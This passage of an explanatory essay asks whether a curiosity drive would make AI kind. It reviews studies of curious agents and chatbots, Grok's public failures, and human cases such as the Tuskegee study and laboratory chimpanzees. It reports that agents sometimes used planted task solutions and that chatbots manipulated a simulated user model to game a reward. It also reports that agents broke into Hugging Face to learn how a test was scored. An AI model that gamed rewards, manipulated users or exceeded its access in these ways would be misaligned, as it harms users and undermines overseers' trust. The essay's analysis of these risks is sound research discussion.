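One objection is that every language model already learns during a conversation, since its predictions improve as more text accumulates. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may satisfy the first two conditions, but reply that the model doesn't choose its actions to improve those predictions, and that the improvement is lost once the text is gone.

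The dispute is partly about a word, but it matters for safety. A model that earns a bonus for unusual wording has no reason to seek a telescope or anyone's private letters, because they wouldn't increase its reward, but a system that meets the third condition could have one. The results of training with such a bonus, good or bad, are therefore poor evidence about the dangers that Yudkowsky and Byrnes describe.

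Amayuelas and colleagues also suggest a test for the third condition. Researchers would offer an agent several actions about equally useful for its task and see whether it preferred the most informative one. They would then remove the intrinsic signal and check that the preference disappeared.

### How curious models are in practice

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents investigate surprising things they come across. They put the complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to see it, and counted how often the agent found the solution and how often it then opened or used it.

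In one set of everyday tasks, such as managing email, the help page listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". The open model gpt-oss-120b saw this line in 97.5 per cent of its attempts and used the command in 0.5 per cent. In another set, where agents typed commands into a computer, three models found the solution file in about 80 per cent of attempts and opened or ran it in 37 to 50 per cent. Giving gpt-oss-120b more time to reason raised its rate of opening or running the file from 11 to 37 per cent.

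Engländer and colleagues conclude that these agents lack curiosity about their environment. But a model that had learned not to cheat might also ignore a file labelled as the solution, so the test might not distinguish restraint from lack of interest. One result counts against this explanation. Telling agents to investigate every file they found increased their use of the planted solutions more than any other instruction did, and it also gave the best scores on the original tasks, which had no planted solutions. The models tested were open models from 2025, well behind the best of late 2026, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

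Chatbots also ask people questions, though mostly not curious ones. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) sorted the questions in four collections of conversations, one of which had human volunteers playing the assistant. They classed between 17 and 28 per cent as curiosity-oriented, such as questions about why something happened or what else might explain it. Most of the others were about practical matters like the format of an answer, or about whether to continue.

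They then showed 50 people a total of 230 examples, each with a direct answer, a practical question and a curious question. People usually preferred the direct answer, but they more often picked the curious question as the one that would keep them thinking. They were most open to questions when they wanted advice or help with creative work.

These questions are weak evidence of whether a model has a curiosity drive. "What assumptions are you making?" is a good question for a teacher to ask even if they already know the answer. A model may also have picked up a curious manner from the text it learned from. In *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025) compared how models express curiosity with questions that people in many countries had posted online. They found that the models showed smaller differences between cultures than people did and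 stayed closer to Western ways of expressing curiosity.

### Learning to ask useful questions

Engineers can reward a model for finding something out instead of for unusual wording. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, did this with the game Twenty Questions, in which one player thinks of a word and the other tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. After each reply, the training software checked what probability the guessing model gave to the secret word. The reward for the question was

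r_int = max(log bₜ − log bₜ₋₁, 0)

where bₜ is that probability after the reply and bₜ₋₁ is the probability before it. If the secret word is "piano" and a question raises its probability from 1 to 4 per cent, the reward is log 4, and raising it from 4 to 16 per cent earns the same again. The model also earned a reward for winning and lost some for taking too long.

A model with 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, won 13 per cent of its games before this training. It won 24 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning and 34 per cent with the extra reward. DeepSeek-V3.2, a general-purpose model more than a hundred times larger, won 14 per cent. The trained models also did better at some tasks they had not practised, including customer service. But training collapsed when the extra reward was given too much weight.

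Unlike information gain, this reward is given only for movement towards the right answer. To calculate it, somebody must already know that answer, which is easy in a guessing game but impossible in most research.

### A chatbot that learns about its user

The closest real case to an AI curious about humans is a chatbot rewarded in training for working out what kind of person it was talking to. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes this training, which was meant to help chatbots adapt to people they knew nothing about beforehand. Ordinary training gives the chatbot a single reward at the end of a conversation, so it has trouble learning that an early question was useful. Ordinary training also favours answers that suit the majority.

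Their method works in four steps:

1. The chatbot says something, and the user replies.
2. A second language model, the user model, reads the conversation so far and gives a probability to each type of user.
3. The training software compares these probabilities with the ones from the previous turn, and rewards the chatbot for the improvement.
4. At the end, the chatbot also gets the ordinary reward for how well it did its job.

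The users were also language models, playing characters the researchers had written. Wan and colleagues compared several formulas for the third step. Suppose a student learns best from stories, and the user model starts at 50 per cent for stories and 50 per cent for hands-on activities, the only other possibility. The chatbot asks a question, and the probability of "stories" rises to 90 per cent. A reward for accuracy equals the rise in the probability of the right answer, 0.4. A reward for certainty equals the fall in the user model's uncertainty, about 0.53 bits. Information gain is also about 0.53 bits.

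If the user model had instead assigned a 90 per cent probability to "hands-on", the reward for accuracy would have been −0.4. The other two rewards would still have been 0.53 bits each, because they don't depend on who the student really is.

In the first task, the chatbot had to recommend one of eight kinds of exercise. Each simulated person had 20 traits, five of which determined the right choice. For example, jogging or hiking was right for an uninjured introvert who liked the outdoors, and a team sport was right for a similar extrovert. The chatbot chose correctly 54 per cent of the time before reinforcement learning, 68.5 per cent after ordinary training and 87.5 per cent after training with the reward for accuracy. The ordinary chatbot often asked about names and hobbies, which made no difference to the recommendation, while the curious one learned to find out whether someone was introverted.

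In the second task, the chatbot taught a student who preferred either stories or hands-on activities. This time the end-of-conversation reward didn't depend on the student's preference. After three turns, the user model identified the preferred style more than 90 per cent of the time if the chatbot had trained with the accuracy reward, compared with about 70 per cent after ordinary training.

### Whether knowing the user meant serving the user

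Wan and colleagues had another language model, Gemini, compare the lessons on how well they suited the student and, separately, on how good the conversation was. The table shows how often Gemini chose the curious chatbot over the one with ordinary training.

| What the chatbot earned reward for | Suited the student better | Better conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, paid in full every turn | 92% | 13% |
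| Rise in accuracy | 57% | 28% |
| Rise in the logarithm of accuracy | 76% | 54% |
| Rise in certainty, right or wrong | 48% | 35% |
| Information gain | 7% | 1% |

Chatbots that knew the student better often had worse conversations. The one that adapted best to students lost on conversation quality 87 per cent of the time. It received its reward again every turn, so it learned to make conversations longer. Rewarding only the rise in accuracy removes that incentive, just as the football bonus gives nothing for touching the ball again and again. Only one of the five rewards produced a chatbot that beat ordinary training on both measures, and its advantage in conversation quality was small.

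The comparison of conversation quality was somewhat unfair to the curious chatbots, because the ordinary chatbot had trained on a reward built from judgments that used the same instructions as the final test. The curiosity reward also had nine times the weight of the ordinary one in this task, and a smaller weight might have reduced quality less.

Information gain did worst by far, although it is the standard measure of learning and works well for an ideal agent. An ideal reasoner that starts with two equally likely styles can expect to gain at most 1 bit over the whole conversation. But the user model was not an ideal reasoner, and the chatbot learned to make the user model's estimate swing from one turn to the next. Each swing between 90 per cent "stories" and 10 per cent, in either direction, earns about 2.5 bits, so a chatbot could keep earning reward this way without learning anything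 about the student.

Knowing people well makes a chatbot better at whatever else it is rewarded for. In the exercise task, better knowledge led to better service because the chatbot also earned a reward for the right recommendation. If a company replaced that reward with a commission on gym memberships and kept the curiosity reward the same, the chatbot would still learn who was introverted, but it would use that knowledge to sell memberships.

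The rewards for a rise don't change which policy is best, so they give an ideal chatbot no reason to value knowledge for its own sake. The most successful reward in the experiment therefore provides little support for the idea that terminal curiosity about people leads to kindness. However, real training doesn't find the best policy, and the reward for a rise in certainty produced bad behaviour even though it doesn't change which policy is best.

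### Privacy and manipulation

That bad behaviour was a mild form of manipulation, which Wan and colleagues call "controlling behavior". A chatbot rewarded for certainty does well if the user model assigns a high probability to one answer, even a wrong one. In the teaching task, the chatbot learned to treat every student as the same type. One chatbot teacher insisted on hands-on activities after the student had said they preferred stories. The version rewarded for a rise in certainty won 96 per cent of comparisons against the ordinary chatbot with students of one type and none with students of the other.

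The chatbot without any curiosity reward also cheated, by adopting a teaching style called "role-playing video", which neither type of student had asked for but which scored well with the reward model. So curiosity wasn't the only cause of the cheating.

Wan and colleagues recommend rewarding accuracy, because the chatbot then gains nothing by misleading the user model. This worked in their experiment partly because the simulated people had fixed traits that the researchers had written down. A company has no such list for its customers. Wan and colleagues suggest training the user model on what people click and finally choose, but a chatbot can influence those choices. If it talks everyone into jogging, "this person wants to jog" becomes an accurate prediction. Mowshowitz has a similar worry, that an AI could make its own forecast of humanity's future come true.

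The effect on privacy depends on what the chatbot is rewarded for learning about a person. The simulated people in the exercise task had religions, political views and gender identities, none of which affected the right recommendation. The chatbot was rewarded only for learning what helped it choose an exercise, and this made it ask fewer irrelevant questions. A company that rewarded its chatbot for predicting everything about a person would reward questions about religion and politics as much as any others.

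None of the formulas penalises asking about something a person would rather keep private, and the simulated people had no privacy to lose. Borah and colleagues treat such probing as a separate, problematic kind of question and warn that even well-meant curiosity can pressure people to reveal sensitive information. A chatbot that cared about its user would sometimes decide not to ask, but one rewarded under these formulas would hold back only if asking reduced its reward in some other way.

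### Grok's stated aims and its record

xAI names curiosity and truth-seeking among Grok's aims, but Grok's public record since 2025 includes several serious failures:

- In May 2025, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation.
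- In July 2025, it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X. xAI apologised and blamed instructions that had made Grok copy the tone of other people's posts, including extremist ones.
- Later that month, users noticed that a new version sometimes searched for Musk's own opinions before answering questions on controversial subjects. xAI changed its instructions again.
- Around the beginning of 2026, Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people, including children, at the request of users. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and xAI restricted the feature.

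Grok's failures in May and July 2025 don't show what a system with a real drive to learn would have done, or whether curiosity makes an AI safe. According to xAI, the failures came from the instructions Grok was running under. There is also no public evidence that xAI trained Grok on a curiosity reward of any kind, and a company can name an aim without building it into the reward.

The record bears on the first premise of Musk's argument, that training will give an AI the intended drive. A system that looks up its owner's opinion before giving its own is not seeking the truth in the way Musk describes. If xAI tried to make Grok a truth-seeker, it had not fully succeeded by July 2025.

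The fake images raise a different problem, because Grok could have produced them even if its beliefs about the women in the photographs were accurate. To refuse, it needed either a rule against such images or some concern for the people in them, and better truth-seeking would not have supplied either.

### Curiosity alongside other values

Anthropic, by contrast, trains its model Claude using a constitution, a document published in January 2026 that describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. The constitution lists curiosity as a desirable trait, but it also asks for honesty, care for the people Claude talks to and others its actions affect, and support for human oversight. It explicitly puts some of these ahead of being helpful when they conflict.

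Anthropic doesn't rely on curiosity to produce kindness. If Claude treats someone well, the reason may be care or honesty, so its good behaviour isn't evidence for Musk's argument, and its bad behaviour wouldn't be evidence against curiosity. Describing a curious character is also different from rewarding a model for each bit of information it learns. A model that plays such a character well might stop asking questions once the conversation no longer called for them.

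A cleaner comparison would need two versions of the same model, one trained to be curious and caring and the other trained only to be curious. Researchers could then give both a chance to learn something interesting by acting against a user's interests.

### Agents that wanted to know how they were scored

Models can also seek information in harmful ways when nobody has asked them to be curious. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

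This looks more like instrumental than terminal curiosity. An agent trained to get high scores can use almost any fact about how the scoring works, just as a student can use the marking scheme for an exam. If the agents had valued knowledge for its own sake, it would be a strange coincidence that they sought knowledge so useful for raising their scores.

But an agent that has often benefited from learning how tests work might come to value that knowledge even when it no longer helps. To find out, researchers could let agents submit their answers, make clear that nothing could change the score, and then see whether they still tried to look at the scoring code. An agent with purely instrumental curiosity would have no reason to look, unless it expected to take a similar test later.

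If the curiosity was instrumental, leaving out a curiosity reward would not have prevented the break-in. The agents would still have pursued a high score, and information about the scoring would still have helped them get it.

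## What human curiosity about people and animals shows

People have often been very curious about other people and animals while holding great power over them. No AI system has yet been in that position with humans, so both sides of the debate argue from human examples. Musk compares humanity's future to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve, while Alexander compares it to that of fruit flies in a laboratory. Psychologists have studied the narrower question of whether people who are curious about others also care more about them.

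### Open interest and prying

Psychologists usually measure curiosity by asking people to rate how well certain statements describe them. In *Curiosity About People* (2006), Renner developed a ten-statement scale and analysed the answers of 311 adults. The statements fell into two groups. One describes open interest, such as enjoying getting to know new people, and the other describes covert prying, such as listening to strangers' conversations on the train or looking into lit windows.

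The two kinds of curiosity had a correlation of 0.41. A correlation measures how closely two scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that they don't. Renner also measured agreeableness, a personality trait that includes warmth and consideration for others. Its correlation was 0.10 with open interest and −0.01 with prying. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.10 means that about 53 of every 100 people with above-average open interest in others are also more agreeable than average, compared with 50 if the two traits were unrelated.

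Prying seems to have more to do with unease. Socially anxious people reported more prying (0.18) and less open interest (−0.15). *Unraveling the Intricacies of Curiosity*, a study in China, found a similar link between prying and social anxiety (0.22). *Covert Social Curiosity, Idle Curiosity, and Fear of Missing Out* (Stefanczyk, Rokosz and colleagues, 2024) found that the three traits in its title were so closely related that they may be one.

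People are also curious about things that hurt others. Scrivner (2021), in *The psychology of morbid curiosity*, developed a scale for interest in the minds of dangerous people, violence, damage to the body, and paranormal dangers. When 137 people chose between morbid and ordinary pictures and descriptions, their scores on the scale accounted for 53 per cent of the variation in how often they chose the morbid ones. Scrivner considers morbid curiosity a normal trait that helps people learn about dangers and so avoid them. Fans of murder documentaries needn't wish anyone harm, but *Examining motivational profiles in the dark personality tetrad* cites evidence that people who enjoy cruelty find violent images rewarding in themselves.

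### Whether curious people care more

General curiosity correlates with both good and bad traits. In *The Light vs. Dark Triad of Personality*, Kaufman, Yaden and colleagues (2019) compared a "light triad" of treating people as ends in themselves, valuing each individual and believing that people are basically good with a "dark triad" of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. In a sample of 194 people, the tendency to seek out new knowledge and experiences had a correlation of 0.34 with the light triad and 0.20 with the dark one. The stronger link with the light triad is mildly encouraging for Musk, but curiosity is a poor guarantee of good treatment because it also correlates with the dark triad.

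Whether more curious people show more empathy depends on which kind researchers measure. Cognitive empathy is understanding what someone else thinks and feels, and emotional empathy is sharing the feeling or being moved by it. In *The Complex Relationship between Curiosity and Empathy*, Lagrange, Litton and colleagues (2022) found that more curious people had more cognitive empathy, but the same amount of emotional empathy or less. Nurses and con artists both need cognitive empathy, so having it doesn't necessarily make someone kind. An AI that studied people closely would presumably develop strong cognitive empathy too.

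Curiosity about people may be more closely linked to empathy than curiosity in general. *Interpersonal Curiosity Predicts Empathy Among Middle School Students* (Uvasheva, Taffe and Way, 2024) found that, among 244 pupils aged roughly 11 to 14, those who were more curious about others were also more empathetic on average, after allowing for ethnicity and gender. This is the result most favourable to the idea that interest in people leads to kindness, but it doesn't show whether curiosity or empathy came first, since children may ask a classmate questions because they already care about the answer.

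Both traits might have a common cause, such as a warm home or a varied life. Morita, Sueyasu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,311 adults in Japan for *Diets and leisure activities are associated with curiosity*. Leisure activities were associated with greater curiosity, and hobbies were also associated with greater cognitive empathy, though not with more concern for others. Someone who joins a choir may become more curious and better at understanding people without either change causing the other.

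### Making people more curious

An experiment could show whether curiosity makes people care more, but few researchers have tried to make people more curious. In *A curiosity intervention to increase open-mindedness and reduce political polarization*, Kashdan (2025) calls his team's method one of the very few published. The team told Americans that members of their own party were more open-minded than most people realise, then asked each participant to write a letter of advice on talking to someone with a seemingly offensive political view. Participants became slightly more curious and more likely to think their party valued diverse views.

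*Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?* (2026) describes a larger trial, in which 2,282 American adults spent 15 minutes discussing energy and climate on a simulated social network full of AI bots. Some versions of the site encouraged curiosity through their norms, their interface design, or both. People on those versions asked more questions and wrote fewer toxic posts. So encouraging curiosity can improve how people treat each other, at least during a short discussion. But being polite takes much less concern than making a sacrifice for someone, and neither experiment showed that curiosity made people more willing to help.

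*Enacting Cultural Interests* reports another set of experiments, in which people who were made to feel connected to a member of another ethnic group became more interested in that group's culture. Acting freely on this interest then helped to reduce their prejudice. This is evidence that curiosity can do some good, but here the curiosity followed from a feeling of friendship, which an AI with only a curiosity reward would lack.

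### The Tuskegee study

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began a study of untreated syphilis in Macon County, Alabama, with the help of the Tuskegee Institute, a Black college. It enrolled about 400 Black men with the disease and 200 without it. The doctors never told the men with syphilis what they had. They said they were treating "bad blood", a local name for various illnesses, and described painful spinal taps as a special free treatment. The men got free meals, medical examinations and burial money, and in return the doctors could perform autopsies.

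The investigators most wanted the autopsies, because these showed exactly what the disease had done to the body. In 1933 one of the doctors, Oliver Wenger, wrote to a colleague that "we have no further interest in these patients until they die". Penicillin became the standard cure for syphilis during the 1940s, but the investigators withheld it and tried to stop the men from getting treatment elsewhere. By the time the study ended in 1972, dozens of the men had died of syphilis or its complications, and some had infected their wives, who passed the disease on to their children.

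Curing the men at Tuskegee would have ended the experiment, which was a study of untreated syphilis. A curious AI might leave some human societies undisturbed for a similar reason. Men at Tuskegee died because they were left untreated, and an AI that held back in the same way might respect people's freedom and still let them die of a disease it could cure.

The study is an imperfect test of curiosity because racism shaped the choice of patients and made it easier to disregard them, and because the doctors believed they were serving public health. Most medical researchers are curious about disease and never treat patients this way. But the Tuskegee doctors had trained to heal people, met their patients in person and followed them for decades, and their interest still didn't make them concerned enough to offer the patients penicillin.

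### Limits on what researchers may do

The study continued for 25 years after judges set out rules that it plainly broke. In 1947 an American court in Nuremberg convicted Nazi doctors who had performed deadly experiments on prisoners. Its judgment included ten principles, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The first requires the voluntary consent of every participant. Others allow participants to leave and require the scientist to stop if continuing is likely to injure, disable or kill someone. But no authority made the Public Health Service apply the code in Alabama.

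Peter Buxtun, an employee of the service, began to object in 1966. In 1969 a panel of experts considered his concerns and decided that the study should go on. He later gave documents to a journalist. The Associated Press published the story in July 1972, and the study ended within months.

In 1974 Congress passed a law that made review boards a requirement for federally funded research on people and set up a commission to work out the ethical principles. The commission's Belmont Report, published in 1979, names three:

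- Respect for persons: researchers must let people decide for themselves, and protect those who can't.
- Beneficence: they must avoid needless harm and weigh the risks against the benefits.
- Justice: they must share the burdens and benefits of research fairly, and not simply use whoever is poor or easy to reach.

Under the federal rules, a review board must have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other connection to the institution. The board can reject a study no matter how much the study would reveal. A researcher who cared only about information would have no reason to accept such a board, except to avoid punishment.

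Doctors helped to write these rules, and Buxtun worked for the agency he exposed, so the limits came partly from within science. They came from concern for the people in the studies, which many scientists share, and from courts and lawmakers with the power to enforce them. Medical research has flourished under these rules, so a strong drive to learn can coexist with firm limits. But if Musk is right that people will lose control of AI, nobody will be able to impose such limits on it from outside.

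### Chimpanzees in the wild

Reserves have not kept chimpanzees safe. The IUCN (2016), which keeps the international list of threatened species, classed chimpanzees as endangered. It noted that many populations live in protected areas, but expected their numbers to keep falling.

Western chimpanzees have fared worst of the four chimpanzee subspecies. Their population fell by more than 80 per cent in 25 years, to about 35,000, according to Mongabay's *western chimpanzee numbers declined by more than 80 percent* (2017). Rainforest Rescue's *Situation of western chimpanzees deteriorating dramatically* gives a similar fall but puts the remaining population at 52,800. Chimpanzees are hard to count, so researchers often estimate their numbers from nests. Mongabay's *10 year plan hopes to give western chimpanzees a fighting chance* (2020) lists the main threats as poaching, disease and the loss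 of forest, mostly to farms and development projects. The World Economic Forum (2021) cites a forecast that Africa's great apes could lose more than 90 per cent of their habitat within 30 years.

People have been fascinated by chimpanzees and have still taken most of their land. This counts against Musk's comparison, but less than it seems to, because the people who clear forests for fields, timber or minerals are mostly not the people who find chimpanzees interesting. A curiosity maximiser wouldn't want fields, but it might want the land for power stations and computers, which would leave the chimpanzees no better off.

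Mountain gorillas are a better example for Musk. Senckenberg, a German natural history institution, credits long and intensive conservation with a rise in their numbers. In the Virunga mountains, counts rose from about 250 in the early 1980s to about 600 in 2016. Tourists' curiosity helps fund this work. Since 2017 Rwanda has charged most foreign visitors 1,500 dollars to spend an hour with a gorilla family. But guards and vets also protect the gorillas every day, and visitors must keep their distance because human diseases can kill gorillas. The whole effort covers only around a thousand animals, so the example fits the existence claim much better than the other two.

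### Chimpanzees in American laboratories

Scientists' treatment of chimpanzees is a closer test, since the scientists wanted knowledge. American researchers trained chimpanzees for space flight and infected them with hepatitis and HIV. They chose chimpanzees because the animals are so much like people. In the 1980s laboratories bred more of them for AIDS research, but chimpanzees with HIV rarely became ill, so they were of little use for studying the disease.

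By the late 1990s American laboratories held about 1,500 chimpanzees, far more than they needed. Alexander expects humans to be in the same position once an AI has learned what it wanted from them. What happened to the chimpanzees then depended on people who valued them for reasons other than research. In 1997 an expert committee advised against killing them to reduce their numbers, and in 2000 Congress passed a law to fund sanctuaries where they could retire.

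Invasive research, which infects, injures or operates on the animals, ended some years later. In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, concluded that most biomedical research on chimpanzees was unnecessary. The National Institutes of Health decided in 2013 to retire most of its chimpanzees, and in 2015 to retire the rest. That year the government extended endangered-species protection to captive chimpanzees, so anyone planning invasive research on them would need a permit.

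Researchers gave up chimpanzees for both scientific and moral reasons. They had found other ways to answer most of their questions, so they lost less by stopping than they would have in 1980. The committee also allowed any remaining research only if it couldn't be done ethically on people and if stopping it would significantly slow progress against serious disease. A drive to learn could lead researchers to drop a method that no longer taught them much, but it wouldn't lead them to pay for the animals' retirement.

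### Jane Goodall

The best evidence for the other side is that close study turned some researchers into protectors. Jane Goodall began watching chimpanzees at Gombe, in what is now Tanzania, in 1960. She gave them names, described their personalities and saw them make tools to fish for termites. In 1986 she went to a conference in Chicago where scientists reported how fast chimpanzees were losing their forests and how laboratories treated them. She left the conference a campaigner, and spent most of her time from then until her death in 2025 travelling to speak for chimpanzees and other animals.

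Her work also changed how other people saw chimpanzees. It is much harder to think of an animal as laboratory equipment after reading about its friendships and grief for its mother. Other researchers followed a similar path, including Roger Fouts, a psychologist who taught chimpanzees sign language and later campaigned against keeping them in laboratories.

But Goodall had loved animals since childhood, and that love took her to Africa. Her research focused it on chimpanzees and taught her about them in detail. The talks she heard in Chicago moved her because she already cared what happened to chimpanzees. Someone who didn't care could have heard the same talks and learned only new facts about forests and cages. The experimenters who infected chimpanzees also studied them closely, often for years, and many never went on to protect them.

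A researcher's presence can protect animals even without such a change of heart. In Taï National Park in Ivory Coast, poachers tend to avoid the area around a long-running chimpanzee research site. But researchers there have also infected chimpanzees with respiratory viruses, killing some of them. They responded by introducing masks, quarantines and a minimum distance from the animals. An observer who wanted only to keep its subjects available for study would have reason to take the same precautions.

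### What people have besides curiosity

All the people in these examples had other motives besides curiosity. Even their interest in each other may not come from general curiosity. Given the choice, chimpanzees and children both preferred videos of individuals interacting to videos of one individual alone (Lewis et al., 2025, *chimpanzees and children are curious about social interactions*). Neuroscience News' *Chimpanzees and Children Share a Curiosity for Social Drama* reports that some chimpanzees gave up food, and some children gave up toys, to watch the interactions. The two species are related and both live in groups, so they probably inherited this interest. The simulated agents that could feel each other's presence came to prefer each other only when they had a separate social reward.

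In *Social Curiosity and Gossip*, Hartung and Renner (2013) suggest that curiosity about other people also helps humans gather information, build relationships and keep some control over their surroundings. As evidence for the role of control, they cite an experiment in which people who had recently lost control over something wanted more revealing information about a person they were due to interview. An AI with a curiosity reward would seek information, and might come to seek control because control would help it learn. It would have no need to belong, the motive most likely to make a curious person kind.

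Wanting to help someone is also different from wanting to hear about them. *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* tested whether people who feel empathy help mainly because they look forward to good news. In one experiment, only some participants expected to learn later how the person they could help was doing. If people helped in order to hear good news, empathy should have led to more helping mainly among those participants. The results didn't fit that explanation, and instead supported the view that people who feel empathy want the other person to be better off. An agent that valued only information would have no reason to help someone it would never hear about again.

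Human correlations between curiosity and kindness may overstate how much kindness curiosity alone would produce, because nearly everyone who fills in a questionnaire also has some empathy and a conscience, and wants others to think well of them. The human record could also overstate the harm curiosity alone would do, because a curiosity reward wouldn't give an AI the racism of the Tuskegee doctors or a farmer's need for land. A language model may still pick up prejudice, and some concern for others, from the human writing it learns from.
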